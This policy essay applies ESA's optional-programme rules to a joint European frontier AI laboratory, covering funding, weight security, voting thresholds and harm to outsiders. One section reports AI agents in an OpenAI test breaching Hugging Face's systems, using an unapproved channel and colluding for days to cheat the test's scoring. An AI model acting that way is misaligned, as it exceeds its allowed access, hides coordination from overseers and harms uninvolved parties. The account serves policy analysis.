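CFG also wants the laboratory to move money and computing time to whichever projects have the highest expected value. A single body has a clear advantage over ESA's optional programmes in doing this. Suppose a laboratory funds five approaches to making models more reliable, at 20 million euros each, and after a year one is plainly the best. A single body can stop the other four and move their remaining money to the best one. If each approach were an optional programme with its own participants, the governments funding the other four would have to agree to hand over their money, possibly to a project led by another country's researchers. This is probably a bigger problem for AI research than for rocket building, because AI researchers often learn within months that an idea does not work.

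But the members of a single body still have to set the common budget either by majority, which Britain and France refused to accept after their experience at CERN, or unanimously, which lets the least interested government keep it low. They could reduce this problem by putting only the work that has to be common into the common budget.

### What belongs in the core

The earlier case for mandatory funding rested on free-riding, since states benefit from shared safety work whether or not they pay for it. In an AI venture, it also matters whether a member that stays out of an activity weakens it for everyone else, and whether the activity loses its value if the people who pay for it are the ones it is supposed to check.

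| Activity | Where it fits best | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security of models and data | Core | One badly protected site can expose everyone's work |
| Testing of models | Core | Testers should not depend on the model's sponsors for money |
| Safety research | Core, with optional additions | All members can use the results |
| Applications | Optional | Governments want different things |
| Specialised models | Optional | Each interests a few countries or industries |
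| Chips and other hardware | Optional | The industry is concentrated in a few countries |
| Large training runs | Disputed | The cost favours optional funding, the shared use favours the core |

Security is the clearest case of an obligation that cannot sensibly be optional for any member with access to something valuable. If six members guard a model carefully and the seventh keeps a copy on a poorly protected server, an attacker will target the seventh member's copy.

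If each programme paid for testing from its own budget, as satellite programmes do, the participating States would be paying the testers of a model they were impatient to use, and might cut testing first when costs rose. If every member pays, the testers also answer to governments that have no stake in the model. It would help if the founding treaty required every optional programme to submit its models to the core's testers, since otherwise the core might have staff and laboratories but no models to test.

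Applications are the closest match to ESA's optional programmes. A model that reads medical scans in Finnish and one that plans freight on the Rhine have different customers, and neither needs all members to pay. Firms will fund some of this work themselves. Eight companies pledged to work together on the day EFAI was launched, and three of them, BMW, Mistral and Siemens, will build models for designing and testing vehicles, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. BMW and Siemens also plan large chip design centres with Airbus and the Dutch firm ASML, so a hardware programme would probably interest France, Germany and the Netherlands much more than Luxembourg.

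Large training runs are harder to assign to either the mandatory core or an optional programme. The argument for the core is that most of the other work, including the applications, will build on a general model, so nearly every member will end up using it. Mandatory funding would also protect the work from collapsing when one government leaves, as the climate mission TRUTHS did.

A budget that needs unanimous consent is very unlikely to keep up with the cost of frontier AI. CFG estimates that the cost of developing a frontier model is growing by a factor of 3.5 each year, while ESA's mandatory science budget is growing by 3.5% a year above inflation. CFG also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to afford frontier training. By comparison, EFAI has 160 million euros a year in private funding.

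On balance, a frontier-scale training run seems suited to an optional programme, with the core budget paying for the smaller models that the venture needs for research and testing. Reluctant governments would avoid the cost of the run, but it would depend on two or three rich states, as Ariane-5 depended on France and West Germany. Those states could get most of what they wanted by threatening to leave.

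### Counting contributions

EFAI's mix of cash and computing time would complicate any rule that gives weight to contributions. ESA's double majority compares sums of money, so a joint AI venture using a similar rule would have to set a monetary value for a GPU hour.

Suppose one government pays 100 million euros into a joint programme, another pays 50 million, and a third supplies 25 million GPU hours. Under ESA's rule, the states in favour of a new phase must provide two-thirds of the contributions. At 2 euros an hour, the third government's contribution is worth 50 million euros, or 25% of the total, and it cannot block a new phase by itself. At 4 euros an hour, its contribution is worth 100 million, or 40%, which is enough to block one. Chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, so a government that had a veto in the first year could lose it in the third without reducing its support.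 The participants could fix the price for a whole phase at the start, which would at least limit the argument to one negotiation.

The founders will also need to decide whether companies get a vote. ESA gives firms contracts but no vote. In EFAI, private partners may supply most of the cash. If their votes were proportional to their funding, they could outweigh the governments, but without any votes they may be less willing to renew their support after five years.

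### Models can be copied

A satellite is a single physical object. Under Article IX of ESA's Convention, even the smallest contributor to a programme can order its products at cost, so a contributor to a rocket programme can buy a rocket. A training run, by contrast, produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, which can be copied for almost nothing, and anyone who has the file can run the model.

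If an AI venture adopted Article IX unchanged, a state could contribute 5 million euros, or 0.5%, to a 1 billion euro training run and receive the same product as a state that paid half a billion. ESA's minimum contribution would help a little by raising the price to 20 million for a state that funds 8% of the mandatory activities, but the participants can waive the minimum, as they did for Ariane-5.

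Withdrawal would also work differently in an AI programme. A state that leaves an ESA programme keeps the rights it has acquired, but rights in an unfinished satellite are not worth much. A state that left an AI programme after the first successful model could take a copy and avoid paying for the later phases.

Each extra copy of the weights raises the risk of theft. Suppose each site holding them has a 2% chance each year of having them stolen, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then 2% with one site, about 13% with seven, and about 33% with twenty. The real figures are unknown, and sites that share the same software would not fail independently, but the risk would still rise with the number of sites. Recovering stolen weights, unlike recovering a stolen satellite part, does not make them harmless, because the thief will have made copies.

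The venture could keep the model's weights at one or two sites and let members use the model over a network. Access could then depend on what each state pays, and the venture could end it when a state leaves. Smaller members would have to trust the host country not to cut them off in a crisis. That is a lot to ask of governments that are joining largely because they worry about depending on American and Chinese suppliers. Having two hosts in different countries might be the least bad answer.

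EFAI, by contrast, is committed to open science. If the laboratory publishes a model's weights, nobody can steal them, but a state that stays out gets the same model as a state that pays, like the free-rider in the debris example. Governments would then pay for benefits that cannot be published, such as having the researchers and new companies at home. CFG favours openness where it is responsible and security where it is necessary, and argues that a frontier laboratory should do security-sensitive research in-house. Someone would then have to decide which results are sensitive. The core's security staff seem better placed to do this than a programme's participants, who have commercial reasons for keeping harmless results to themselves.

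### Programmes that feed one another

ESA's programmes depend on one another to some extent, since its satellites need rockets, but a state can buy a launch without joining the rocket programme. AI programmes depend on one another more heavily. Developers make a specialised model by training a general one further on data from the field, and they can use a strong model to write code, produce training data or check weaker models' work. A model that four states paid to train could therefore contribute to every other programme in the venture.

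Suppose a government refuses to fund the large training run and joins only the medical programme. If the medical programme builds on the large model, that government benefits from something it did not pay for, and has the model in its hospitals even if it objected to it on principle. ESA's rule that non-participants may not vote on questions concerning "exclusively" one programme would be difficult to apply, because few questions would concern only one.

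Charging for reuse would address the financial problem, but the price matters because a government that can join later has a reason to wait until it knows whether the run has worked. Suppose five states could each pay 120 million euros towards a 600 million euro run with a 50% chance of producing a model worth 400 million to each of them, and a 50% chance of producing nothing. A state that joins at the start can expect to gain 80 million on average (half of 400 million, less 120 million). If it instead waits while the other four go ahead, and pays its 120 million only after a success, it gains 280 million half of the time, or 140 million on average, so each state would rather wait while the others go ahead.

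To remove the temptation to wait, latecomers have to pay for the risk they avoided. The fair price is the original share divided by the chance of success, here 120 million divided by 0.5, or 240 million. A state that waited would then gain 160 million half the time, an average of 80 million, the same as if it had joined at the start. ESA's Ariane-5 rules charged latecomers a share of only some of the earlier spending. Since nobody knows the chance of success beforehand, the participants would have to agree on a surcharge when they write the Declaration, before anyone knows who will be late.

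### One big machine or seven small ones

Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and connections are much faster within one building than between cities. Developers can spread a training run over several sites, but they lose some efficiency and have more points of failure.

The seven governments could promise EFAI enough computing time in total and still be unable to train the model they want, if that time is split among separate national machines. A training run on 10,000 chips for 90 days uses 21.6 million GPU hours, about a fifth of what the governments plan to provide each year. If the hours came in equal parts from seven national machines, each would provide the equivalent of about 1,600 chips, and the same run on one of them would take a year and a half.

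Geographical return favours the second arrangement, because every government would like a machine, and the jobs around it, on its own territory. The EU already has 19 smaller computing centres, called AI factories (European Commission, *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*). It has also opened a 30 billion euro call for up to seven much larger gigafactories, but only about 1 billion is committed so far (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*). Seven is better than 19 for this purpose, but still more than CFG's upper limit of five.

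Geographical return would also have less to distribute than it does in space, because the chips for the gigafactories will be American, as Stan pointed out. If a venture collects 1,000 million euros and spends 600 million on chips from outside, 400 million is left for contracts in member states. A government that contributes 100 million should get 10% of those contracts, or 40 million euros of work. Its return coefficient would be 1, but finance ministers who are used to ESA would notice that less of their contribution had come back as contracts.

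It would be better to return computing time. A state that pays 10% could receive a guaranteed share of the hours for its own researchers, wherever the machine stands. But dividing all the hours this way would recreate the small allocations that make large runs impossible, and would conflict with CFG's aim of sending resources to the best projects. The venture might guarantee 30% of the hours in proportion to payments and award the rest on merit. Out of EFAI's 100 million hours, a state paying 10% would then be guaranteed 3 million, or about 340 chips running all year, and 70 million would be available for the largest projects. The right proportion depends on how much the members trust whoever judges merit.

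### What non-participants may see

ESA tells the whole Council a good deal about its optional programmes. Secrecy was never a central problem, because knowing how a weather satellite works is little help without a factory to build it. In AI, however, a short description of a better training method can help a competitor a great deal, and an attacker might learn from a detailed test report which safeguards a model lacks.

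The participants will therefore want to tell non-participants as little as possible, which will make it hard for non-participants to use the rights that ESA's system gives them. Non-participants vote on whether to accept a programme, so they need to know what it is. They may also want to join later, and would then have to judge the price. They also pay for the core's testers, whose most important findings would concern a programme they are not part of.

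A workable rule would share test results with all members while leaving the training methods and weights with the programme's participants. Testers employed by the venture, not by any government, would have full access to every model and would report on its capabilities, its protections and any incidents. This arrangement would be easier to keep if researchers worked in mixed national teams. CFG recommends such teams for a different reason, to help resources flow to the best projects, and cites CERN, which has 24 member states and more than 100 nationalities, as the precedent.

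Under this rule, a government may not believe a summary when it cannot see the evidence. Governments could name a few experts with security clearance to inspect the full reports, but then more people could leak them. Observers in EFAI's sister consortium have a similar intermediate status, though open digital tools involve far fewer secrets.

### Three years and 3.6 months

ESA's ministers hold their main funding meetings about every three years. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published by the AI evaluator METR in November 2026, tracks the length of tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. On METR's mostly software-related tasks, this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would double ten times between two ministerial meetings, a roughly thousandfold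 increase. The trend may well slow before then, and it covers only one kind of work, but even a fraction of that change would make a three-year-old plan outdated.

Optional participation makes it easier to leave out unwilling parties, but those that join still need time to agree, and Europe's record on this is not encouraging. The European Frontier AI Initiative (EFAI) was announced in November 2025 and was due to launch in late March 2026 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*). In February its organisers wanted to start with reinforcement learning, AI agents, AI for machines such as robots, and models that predict how the physical world behaves, but they had not settled the funding, location or leadership (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*). EFAI launched eight months late. If the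 laboratory opens in spring 2027 as expected, about a year and a half will have passed since the announcement, or five of METR's doublings.

ESA's cost rules would also work poorly for a programme that aimed to keep up with the frontier. If the cost of keeping up grew 3.5-fold a year, the programme would take less than eight weeks to pass the 20% overrun that allows participants to leave, and by the next ministerial meeting it would need 43 times its original budget. The cost of meeting a fixed aim, such as matching the best model available when the programme started, would tend to fall as methods improved. The Declaration would need to specify which kind of aim the governments were funding.

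Shorter phases are the natural way to adapt the model. Every three years, ministers could agree on a programme's purpose and the most they would spend, then let delegates, who can meet at a few weeks' notice, decide when to release the money. For example, if members pledged 900 million euros, the laboratory might receive 300 million at once and the rest in two parts, each after a double-majority vote on the latest test results. ESA's Council already works between ministerial meetings, so this would extend an existing practice.

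More frequent phases would need clearer boundaries between them. ELDO's members argued over whether a revised plan counted as a new programme. Members of a joint AI laboratory could have the same argument several times a year, over whether a model trained with ten times the computing power, or an old model given new tools, is still the project that governments agreed to. Counting the computing power used in training would be a simple test, but it would miss a model that becomes much more capable through better methods. Participants could therefore also let the core's testers decide whether a model has changed enough to need a new vote.

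Faster decisions also have drawbacks. ESA gives members three months to declare that they are not interested in a programme, which is nearly one of METR's doubling periods but not long for a government that has to consult several ministries and a parliament. If the period were cut to three weeks, a small state with few AI specialists would often have to choose between joining a programme it did not understand and staying out of one it needed. ESA counts members that do not respond as participants. For fast-moving AI programmes, the founders might prefer to count them as having declined, so that no government joins a training run by failing to answer a letter.

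## When does opting out fail to protect a state?

Opting out fails to protect a state when a project can harm countries that did not join it. A government that stays out avoids wasting money on a rocket, for example, but it may suffer as much as the participants if they build something that causes an accident abroad.

### The cost of deciding and the cost of being outvoted

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock consider how many members of a group should have to agree before the group acts. They weigh two costs. The cost of reaching a decision, mostly time and bargaining, rises as more members have to agree, steeply so near unanimity. The external cost, which is the harm or expense that other people's decisions put on a member, falls as more members have to agree. It is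 zero under unanimity because any member can stop a decision that would hurt it. The best rule is the one with the lowest total cost.

In a hypothetical group of five states, if three votes are enough to pass a decision, each state expects to lose 30 from decisions it opposed and spend 5 on negotiating, for a total of 35. If four votes are required, it expects to lose 12 and spend 10, for a total of 22. Under unanimity it loses nothing but spends 40. Requiring four votes is therefore the best rule. If negotiating were free, unanimity would be best, as Buchanan and Tullock point out in their chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*.

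External costs can come from having to pay for something, as when a taxpayer funds services for people in another district, or from someone else's activity, as when a factory's smoke dirties a neighbour's laundry. Opting out of a programme protects a state only from the first kind. The state keeps its money but can still be harmed by what the participating states do.

An optional programme makes deciding easier because only the states that want it have to agree. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock similarly recommend organising joint work in the smallest group that contains its side effects. A majority takes 51 people in a town of 100 voters and 501 in a town of 1,000, so the smaller town needs less bargaining. But they consider a group too small if the harm it does to outsiders outweighs the extra negotiation needed to include them. A family's choices about schooling,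 for example, affect its neighbours most, the rest of the city less, and a family across the country hardly at all. A school district should therefore expand until the remaining effects on outsiders are too small to justify more bargaining.

Buchanan and Tullock argue that freedom to move also protects people. Someone who dislikes a town's decisions can leave, so those decisions cannot leave them worse off than moving would. A government that opts out of a programme stops paying for it, but cannot move its territory away from the programme's effects.

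The economist Mancur Olson applied related reasoning to the division of work between levels of government in *The Principle of "Fiscal Equivalence"* (1969). Feld explains in *Fiscal Federalism and Political Decision Structures* that, under this principle, the same people should benefit from a public service, pay for it and decide on it. Otherwise a government will tend to disregard how its policies affect people beyond its borders.

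ESA's optional programmes fit Olson's principle quite well. The participating States pay, take the decisions and receive most of the contracts, and few space projects do much harm to anyone else. One exception is Envisat, an ESA satellite that stopped responding in 2012 and is still in orbit, where it could collide with any country's satellites. But debris mostly endangers other spacecraft, so ESA's members have had little reason to ask how much danger a programme may create for states outside it.

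### Twenty states and one project

In another invented example, three of twenty states run a project that is worth 100 to each of them after costs. The project might also cause an accident, with an expected harm of 20 to each of the twenty states. Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so 20 could mean a 1% chance of losing 2,000.

The three states weigh a gain of 300 against an expected loss of 60 and go ahead. The other seventeen expect to lose 340 between them, so the world is 100 worse off. This can happen even if the three are neither careless nor hostile, because they have correctly weighed their own gains and losses but ignored the losses to the other seventeen.

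The result depends on the size of the harm:

| Expected harm to each state | Three participants | Seventeen others | All twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +285 | −85 | +200 |
| 15 | +255 | −255 | 0 |
| 20 | +240 | −340 | −100 |
| 50 | +150 | −850 | −700 |
| 100 | 0 | −1,700 | −1,700 |

The project is good for the world only if the expected harm to each state is below 15, but the three participants gain from running it whenever that harm is below 100. The gap narrows as more states take part. If ten states joined and each gained 100, the project would be good for the world at any harm below 50. If all twenty joined, it would be good for the world whenever it was good for the participants.

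Optional participation is most dangerous when a few rich states can fund a project alone, because fewer of the affected states then have a vote than if the project needed many funders.

### Which harms from AI stay with the participants?

Opting out protects a state from wasting money on a failed project. If three members of a joint AI venture spend 600 million euros on a training run and the model is useless, the members that stayed out lose no money. ESA's founders had this kind of loss in mind, and their rules handle it well.

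Opting out of a technology venture may not protect a state from its accidents. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was running AI agents in a cybersecurity test in July 2026 when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. METR investigated with Redwood Research, a group that works on AI safety. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used an unapproved communication channel. Agents then spent several days working together on ways to cheat the test's scoring.

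Hugging Face had no part in the test. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, and said it had found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site. It did not yet know whose agents were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

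The known damage was limited, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, did not think OpenAI had meant any harm. But Hugging Face could not have avoided the risk by opting out, because nobody had asked it to take part. Legal action came only afterwards. A public interest law group sued OpenAI in September (Lotz 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). California sued in November, and OpenAI objected that the state seemed to be singling it out (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). A government in Hugging Face's position would be worse off in one respect, since it usually cannot take another government to an international court without that government's consent.

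METR has documented dozens of other incidents of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies and not only OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Many may have harmed nobody outside the company concerned, but a joint laboratory that ran capable agents would probably have incidents of its own.

A stolen model also puts outsiders at risk, because the thief can use it against any country, whether or not that country helped pay for the training. The participants may therefore spend too little on security. Suppose a theft would cost each of the twenty states 1,000 million euros, and better security would cut the yearly chance of one from 2% to 1%. The improvement would save each state 10 million a year on average, or 200 million for all twenty, but only 30 million for the three that run the project. If it cost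 50 million a year, the three would have no financial reason to buy it, although it would save the twenty states four times that much. Funding security from a venture's common budget would take the other members' interests into account, but not those of states outside the venture.

Competitive pressure can do harm even if nothing goes wrong. If three states build a much stronger model, their neighbours may fear for their industries or defences and respond by starting their own projects, shortening tests or loosening rules. A government that stayed out because it wanted everyone to go slowly would then have to choose between falling behind and joining a race it had hoped to prevent.

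### Building something together and agreeing not to build it

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett distinguishes global problems that one state or a small group can solve for everyone from problems that need restraint from all states. The book has a chapter on each, and the second is about "agreeing what states ought not to do".

An earlier paper by Barrett, in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), gives examples of both. CERN and the fusion reactor ITER are probably too expensive for any one country to build for its own benefit, but a group can pay for them, and the research does not suffer when other countries stay out. Polio vaccines needed even less cooperation. An American charity paid for the research, and health workers now use the vaccines around the world.

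Chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, were a different kind of problem because every country may gain from a worldwide ban, but each may gain most if it keeps using them while all the others stop. Barrett adds that if only some countries cut their pollution, their industries' costs rise, and production can move to countries that have made no cuts. AI developers could likewise move if only the cautious states restricted them.

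ESA's model suits projects like CERN. Britain stayed out of developing Ariane-5, and the rocket still flew. But a right to opt out can defeat an agreement on restraint, because the states most likely to use it are those whose behaviour the others want to change. Barrett describes a version of this in public health. The World Health Organization's disease regulations bind every member that does not explicitly reject them, much as ESA's members join a programme unless they declare themselves not interested. A state that opts out of a rocket programme mainly loses contracts, but one that opts out of reporting outbreaks leaves its neighbours without warning.

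The outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, showed how much such a warning can matter. The regulations then in force covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever, so China had no legal duty to report SARS. Chinese authorities kept the outbreak secret, and the disease spread around the world within weeks.

Some projects belong to both of Barrett's categories. In a review of *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly (2009) gives the example of a missile system for diverting an asteroid, which one country could build to everyone's benefit. But if a mission only partly diverted the asteroid, the impact could move from one country to another, and the second country would want a say beforehand. Similarly, the sponsors of a frontier AI project may see a good that three states can supply, while a worried neighbour sees a danger that will go away only if every state able to create it holds back.

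### The most worried state loses its vote

An ESA member that stays out of a programme cannot vote on questions that concern only that programme. This rule is reasonable when the main issue is how to spend the participants' money, but when the issue is danger, it denies a vote to the states that object most.

Suppose twenty governments estimate the chance that a project will cause a serious accident, and their estimates run from 1% to 20% in one-point steps. The average is 10.5%. If only the three governments with the lowest estimates join, the average among those with a vote is 2%. The three may be right, since they will know the project best. But if the danger is greater than they think, the governments that suspected it have no vote on how much testing to do or whether to start the next phase.

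All members vote on whether to accept a programme, so the seventeen outsiders in the earlier example could refuse the project. However, that vote comes before the work starts, when governments know least about the risks. They might accept a training run with an expected harm of 5 to each state, which leaves the twenty better off by 200, and learn two years later that the expected harm is closer to 20. By then the states that stayed out can no longer vote on the programme, and countries outside the organisation never could. If EFAI copied ESA's rules, those countries would include the twenty EU members that did not found it, unless they joined.

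A worried government could join a programme in order to vote against it. If only one did, it could not block a new phase, because the original three would have the three votes out of four required. If two joined, a new phase would need four votes out of five, and the three could not pass it alone. But the two would have to help pay for a project they feared, and they might still not stop it, since ESA's rules let the willing states carry on among themselves after a failed vote.

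This matters more if governments can predict which side they will be on. Buchanan and Tullock argue that people can agree on fair voting rules partly because nobody knows whether they will be in the majority or the minority on later questions. They warn that their theory has little relevance to societies where coalitions are permanent and predictable and one has a clear advantage. Many of ESA's members have been on both sides, joining some programmes and skipping others. But a government with a small budget and no large computing centre can expect to be outside almost every frontier AI project. When the founders write the rules, it has good reason to object if they leave such projects entirely to the states that pay for them.

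### Outsiders may gain too

The twenty-state example leaves out any benefit to the seventeen. If the project were also worth 6 to each of them, that would add 102 in benefits, and the world would be 2 better off instead of 100 worse off. Each of the seventeen would still have a net loss of 14, so all of them would veto the project if they could.

Research often benefits countries that did not fund it. Barrett cites an estimate by the economists Coe, Helpman and Hoffmaister that research spending in industrial countries may have raised output in developing countries by about $22 billion, almost half of that year's official development aid. An AI laboratory that publishes its work, as EFAI intends to, could help countries that pay nothing towards it. Free-riding, though a nuisance for participants, would then partly compensate outsiders for the risk. But publishing a model also gives criminals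 access to it, and the gains and the harm may not go to the same countries. A state with strong universities could make good use of a free model, while one with weak computer security might mainly suffer attacks.

The example also leaves out the harm that would occur without the project. American companies already build the most capable models, with far more computing power than EFAI will have. If 15 of the expected harm of 20 would come from these companies anyway, the three states' project adds only 5, and the table then shows a gain of 200 for the world. This is probably the best argument for letting a modest European project go ahead without giving its neighbours a veto.

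Rival groups can all reason in this way. Suppose two groups of three states each plan a project worth 100 to every participant. The expected harm to each of the twenty states is 30 if one project goes ahead and 35 if both do. A group that expects its rival to proceed will calculate that its own project adds only 5 to the harm per state, or 100 in total, against a gain of 300. Both groups therefore go ahead. They gain 600 between them but cause total harm of 700, leaving the twenty states collectively 100 worse off than if neither project had started. A veto within one group would not solve this, because the other group would carry on. The two groups would need the kind of mutual restraint that Barrett describes.

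### How large is the risk?

In the first example, an expected harm of 20 could mean a 1% chance of losing 2,000. If the chance is 0.1% instead, the expected harm is 2, and the project makes the world 260 better off. The project breaks even at a 0.75% chance. No existing method can reliably distinguish 0.5% from 1% for a kind of accident that has never happened. Two governments with the same evidence can therefore disagree in good faith about whether a project should exist.

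Physicists had a similar argument around 2000, when the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider began work at Brookhaven in the United States. Some people feared that its collisions could create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. Most physicists considered the risk negligible, partly because cosmic rays have caused comparable collisions for billions of years. Critics replied that a small probability is not negligible if the accident would kill everyone. For example, a one-in-50-million chance of killing six billion people amounts to 120 expected deaths. The collider has since run for more than two decades without such harm. Nobody outside the United States had a vote on it, and if every government had held a veto, it might never have started.

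Governments may also disagree about what counts as harm. Anomaly criticises Barrett for treating international bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as global public goods, when many people have no settled opinion on them and others want the technology. The same objection applies to a halt in frontier AI, since a government that hopes AI will speed up medical research might count the delay as the harm. Daniel Ellsberg made a related point against Olson in *Public Goods and Public Bads* (1969), arguing that deciding which goods a government should produce is intensely political. His example was police who harassed residents of poor neighbourhoods in the name of keeping order.

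### What a veto can block

If outsiders had a veto, they could use it to bargain as well as to protect themselves. Buchanan and Tullock argue that under unanimity each member has a monopoly over its own consent, which all the others need, and the stubborn members get the best terms. Britain secured a cut in its share of ELDO's budget in much this way.

When the expected harm is 5 to each state, the three participants expect to be 285 better off. They could pay each of the other seventeen states 6, a total of 102, and everyone would be better off than without the project. But if each of the seventeen has a veto and demands 17, the total is 289 and the three abandon the project. The seventeen then get nothing, although each would have gained from a payment of 6. A government could also claim that its high price reflects a high estimate of the risk, and its partners would find it hard to prove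 otherwise.

Buchanan and Tullock conclude that no single voting rule suits every decision. People will accept slow, laborious bargaining to protect themselves from decisions that could do severe damage, but not for most ordinary decisions. ESA's usual rules seem sufficient for a model that reads medical scans, while a training run that might produce a system its developers cannot control is a much better candidate for near-unanimity. Governments would have to decide which rule applies before they know what a model can do, and those that want to build it are likely to judge it safer than those that do not.

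## What could replace a veto over a programme that endangers outsiders?

A joint venture can protect states that stay out of a dangerous programme without giving each of them a veto. Its founders could require majority approval before a programme starts, write safety rules that cover every programme, or require a large majority for a few decisions. They could also make participants consult and compensate the states they put at risk, and limit what members build outside the venture. Each safeguard has to work even if a government holds out for better terms or leaves to escape the rules.

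### A majority vote before the start

Suppose a joint AI venture of twenty states copied ESA's rule that a majority of all members must accept a programme before it starts. Three governments that wanted to run a frontier project would need the votes of eight others.

No single government could block the project, or ask much for its vote, because the three participants could seek another government's vote instead. But they would only have to satisfy the states whose votes they needed. In the earlier example, the project is worth 100 to each of the three participants and has an expected harm of 20 to each of the twenty states, so the three expect a net gain of 240 between them. If they offer eight outsiders 21 each, perhaps in contracts or access to the model, those eight gain 1 each and vote yes. The three keep 72, the other nine outsiders lose 180 between them, and the world is still 100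 worse off.

A higher threshold makes this more expensive. The table shows what the three would keep after paying each outsider they need 1 more than its expected harm. The project is bad for the world if the harm is 20 and good if the harm is 5.

| Votes needed | Outsiders to persuade | Left for the three, harm of 20 | Left for the three, harm of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (majority) | 8 | 72 | 237 |
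| 14 (two-thirds) | 11 | 9 | 219 |
| 15 (three-quarters) | 12 | −12 | 213 |
| 20 (unanimity) | 17 | −117 | 183, if nobody asks for more |

If fifteen states must agree, the bad project fails, the good one passes, and blocking any project takes six states. This threshold would not stop every bad project. A project with an expected harm of 16 to each state would leave the world 20 worse off, but its sponsors could still afford to buy the votes they need.

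ESA normally holds this vote only once. An AI venture could repeat it at stages named in advance, such as a training run above a certain size or a model's first release, when members would know more about the risks.

The vote decides only whether a project may use the venture's staff, facilities and name, so it does little to restrain a government that can afford to act alone. A rich member that lost the vote could leave and run the project at home, and would no longer have to explain it to its former partners. Leaving would be harder if the chips it needed were in other members' countries.

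### Safety rules for every programme

ESA has rules on space debris that apply whoever pays for a mission. In November 2022 its ministers encouraged the director general to take a "zero-debris approach", and a year later ESA adopted a new policy (ESA, 2023). It covers the spacecraft and launches that ESA buys, its contributions to joint missions with other countries, and any spacecraft it operates. The aims for 2030 include cutting the time a dead satellite may stay in orbit from 25 years to five, preventing break-ups, and ending the deliberate release of covers and caps (ESA, 2024).

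A project that cannot meet a requirement needs a waiver. The director responsible for the project applies to the head of ESA's Independent Safety Office, who convenes a panel of independent experts. The head of the office also chairs a board that assesses the request and makes a recommendation, and the director general decides. Under the earlier policy (ESA, 2014), two directors decided on waivers, one of whom ran the programme that needed the exemption.

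*Lessons Learnt from the First 18 Months*, by Letizia, Ventura and colleagues, is the safety office's account of how this works in practice. The board met five times in that period. When the board considers a waiver, it asks whether the project is doing as much as its budget and launch date allow. Projects that had already completed preliminary design could keep the design rules agreed earlier. Of the missions the office reviewed in 2024, 59% were closely aligned with the new principles. This figure is the office's assessment of its own policy, and it includes some missions that met the main principles although the new rules did not formally apply to them.

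The office found that ESA was due to operate only 48% of the systems reviewed. It also found that ESA's role in the rest ends with development, so ESA can require a satellite to be capable of safe disposal but can only advise the operator to dispose of it safely. An AI venture that handed finished models to its members would have the same problem, and would need to write safeguards into the terms of access.

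The other finding is that no project had submitted a newly required assessment of how bright its satellites will appear to astronomers. The projects said ESA had not provided a method, although researchers had published some. Similarly, a rule that an AI model must not help anyone build a biological weapon would mean little until testers had agreed how to measure such help.

Common safety rules handle a lone holdout well, because no state votes on individual waivers. They also protect states that stayed out of a programme, without those states having to bargain for it. But much depends on who can relax the rules. ESA's policy is an instruction from the director general, who grants the waivers, and it expires in November 2027 unless ESA extends it. Under the same arrangement in an AI venture, the head of the laboratory would decide whether to delay the laboratory's own model. The founders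 could instead put the rules in the treaty, let a simple majority tighten them and require three-quarters to loosen them. The core's testers, rather than the laboratory's management, could decide on waivers.

The rules would not apply to a state that left. ESA's debris policy covers ESA's work, and a member that builds a satellite without the agency is bound by its own national law and any treaties it has joined.

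### A short list of reserved decisions

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026), the research group Forethought proposes "Intelsat for AGI", an international project modelled on Intelsat, the satellite consortium in which the United States began with most of the votes. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can.

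The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries and companies could join later by buying equity.

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10%, half shared equally and half by population |
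| Later members, including companies | 23%, sold in stages |

Votes are proportional to equity, except that companies and individuals have no votes. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founding members. Forethought's examples of major decisions are alignment targets (the basic principles a model should follow), deployment and the release of model weights. The draft treaty in the same paper adds choosing the company to build the AI, transferring intellectual property to companies, excluding would-be members, deciding which countries are in good standing, amendments and enforcement.

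Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and the rest in other founders' countries, with kill switches that the leaders of all the founding members could use. The project would encrypt each model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that at least six would have to agree to unlock them. Forethought suggests a technique like Shamir's secret sharing, which could split a key into nine pieces so that any six are enough to rebuild it but any five give no information about it.

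The United States would have a veto over every major decision, because the others could never reach two-thirds of the votes without it. No other founder could block a major decision alone, but any four could do so together, because six founders must also agree. The eight smaller founders have 15% between them, just enough to bring the American 52% above two-thirds. But if companies bought all of the 23% and their non-voting shares did not count towards the total, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, and would pass the two-thirds test alone. The draft treaty omits the requirement for six founders, so in that case the United States could take even major decisions by itself.

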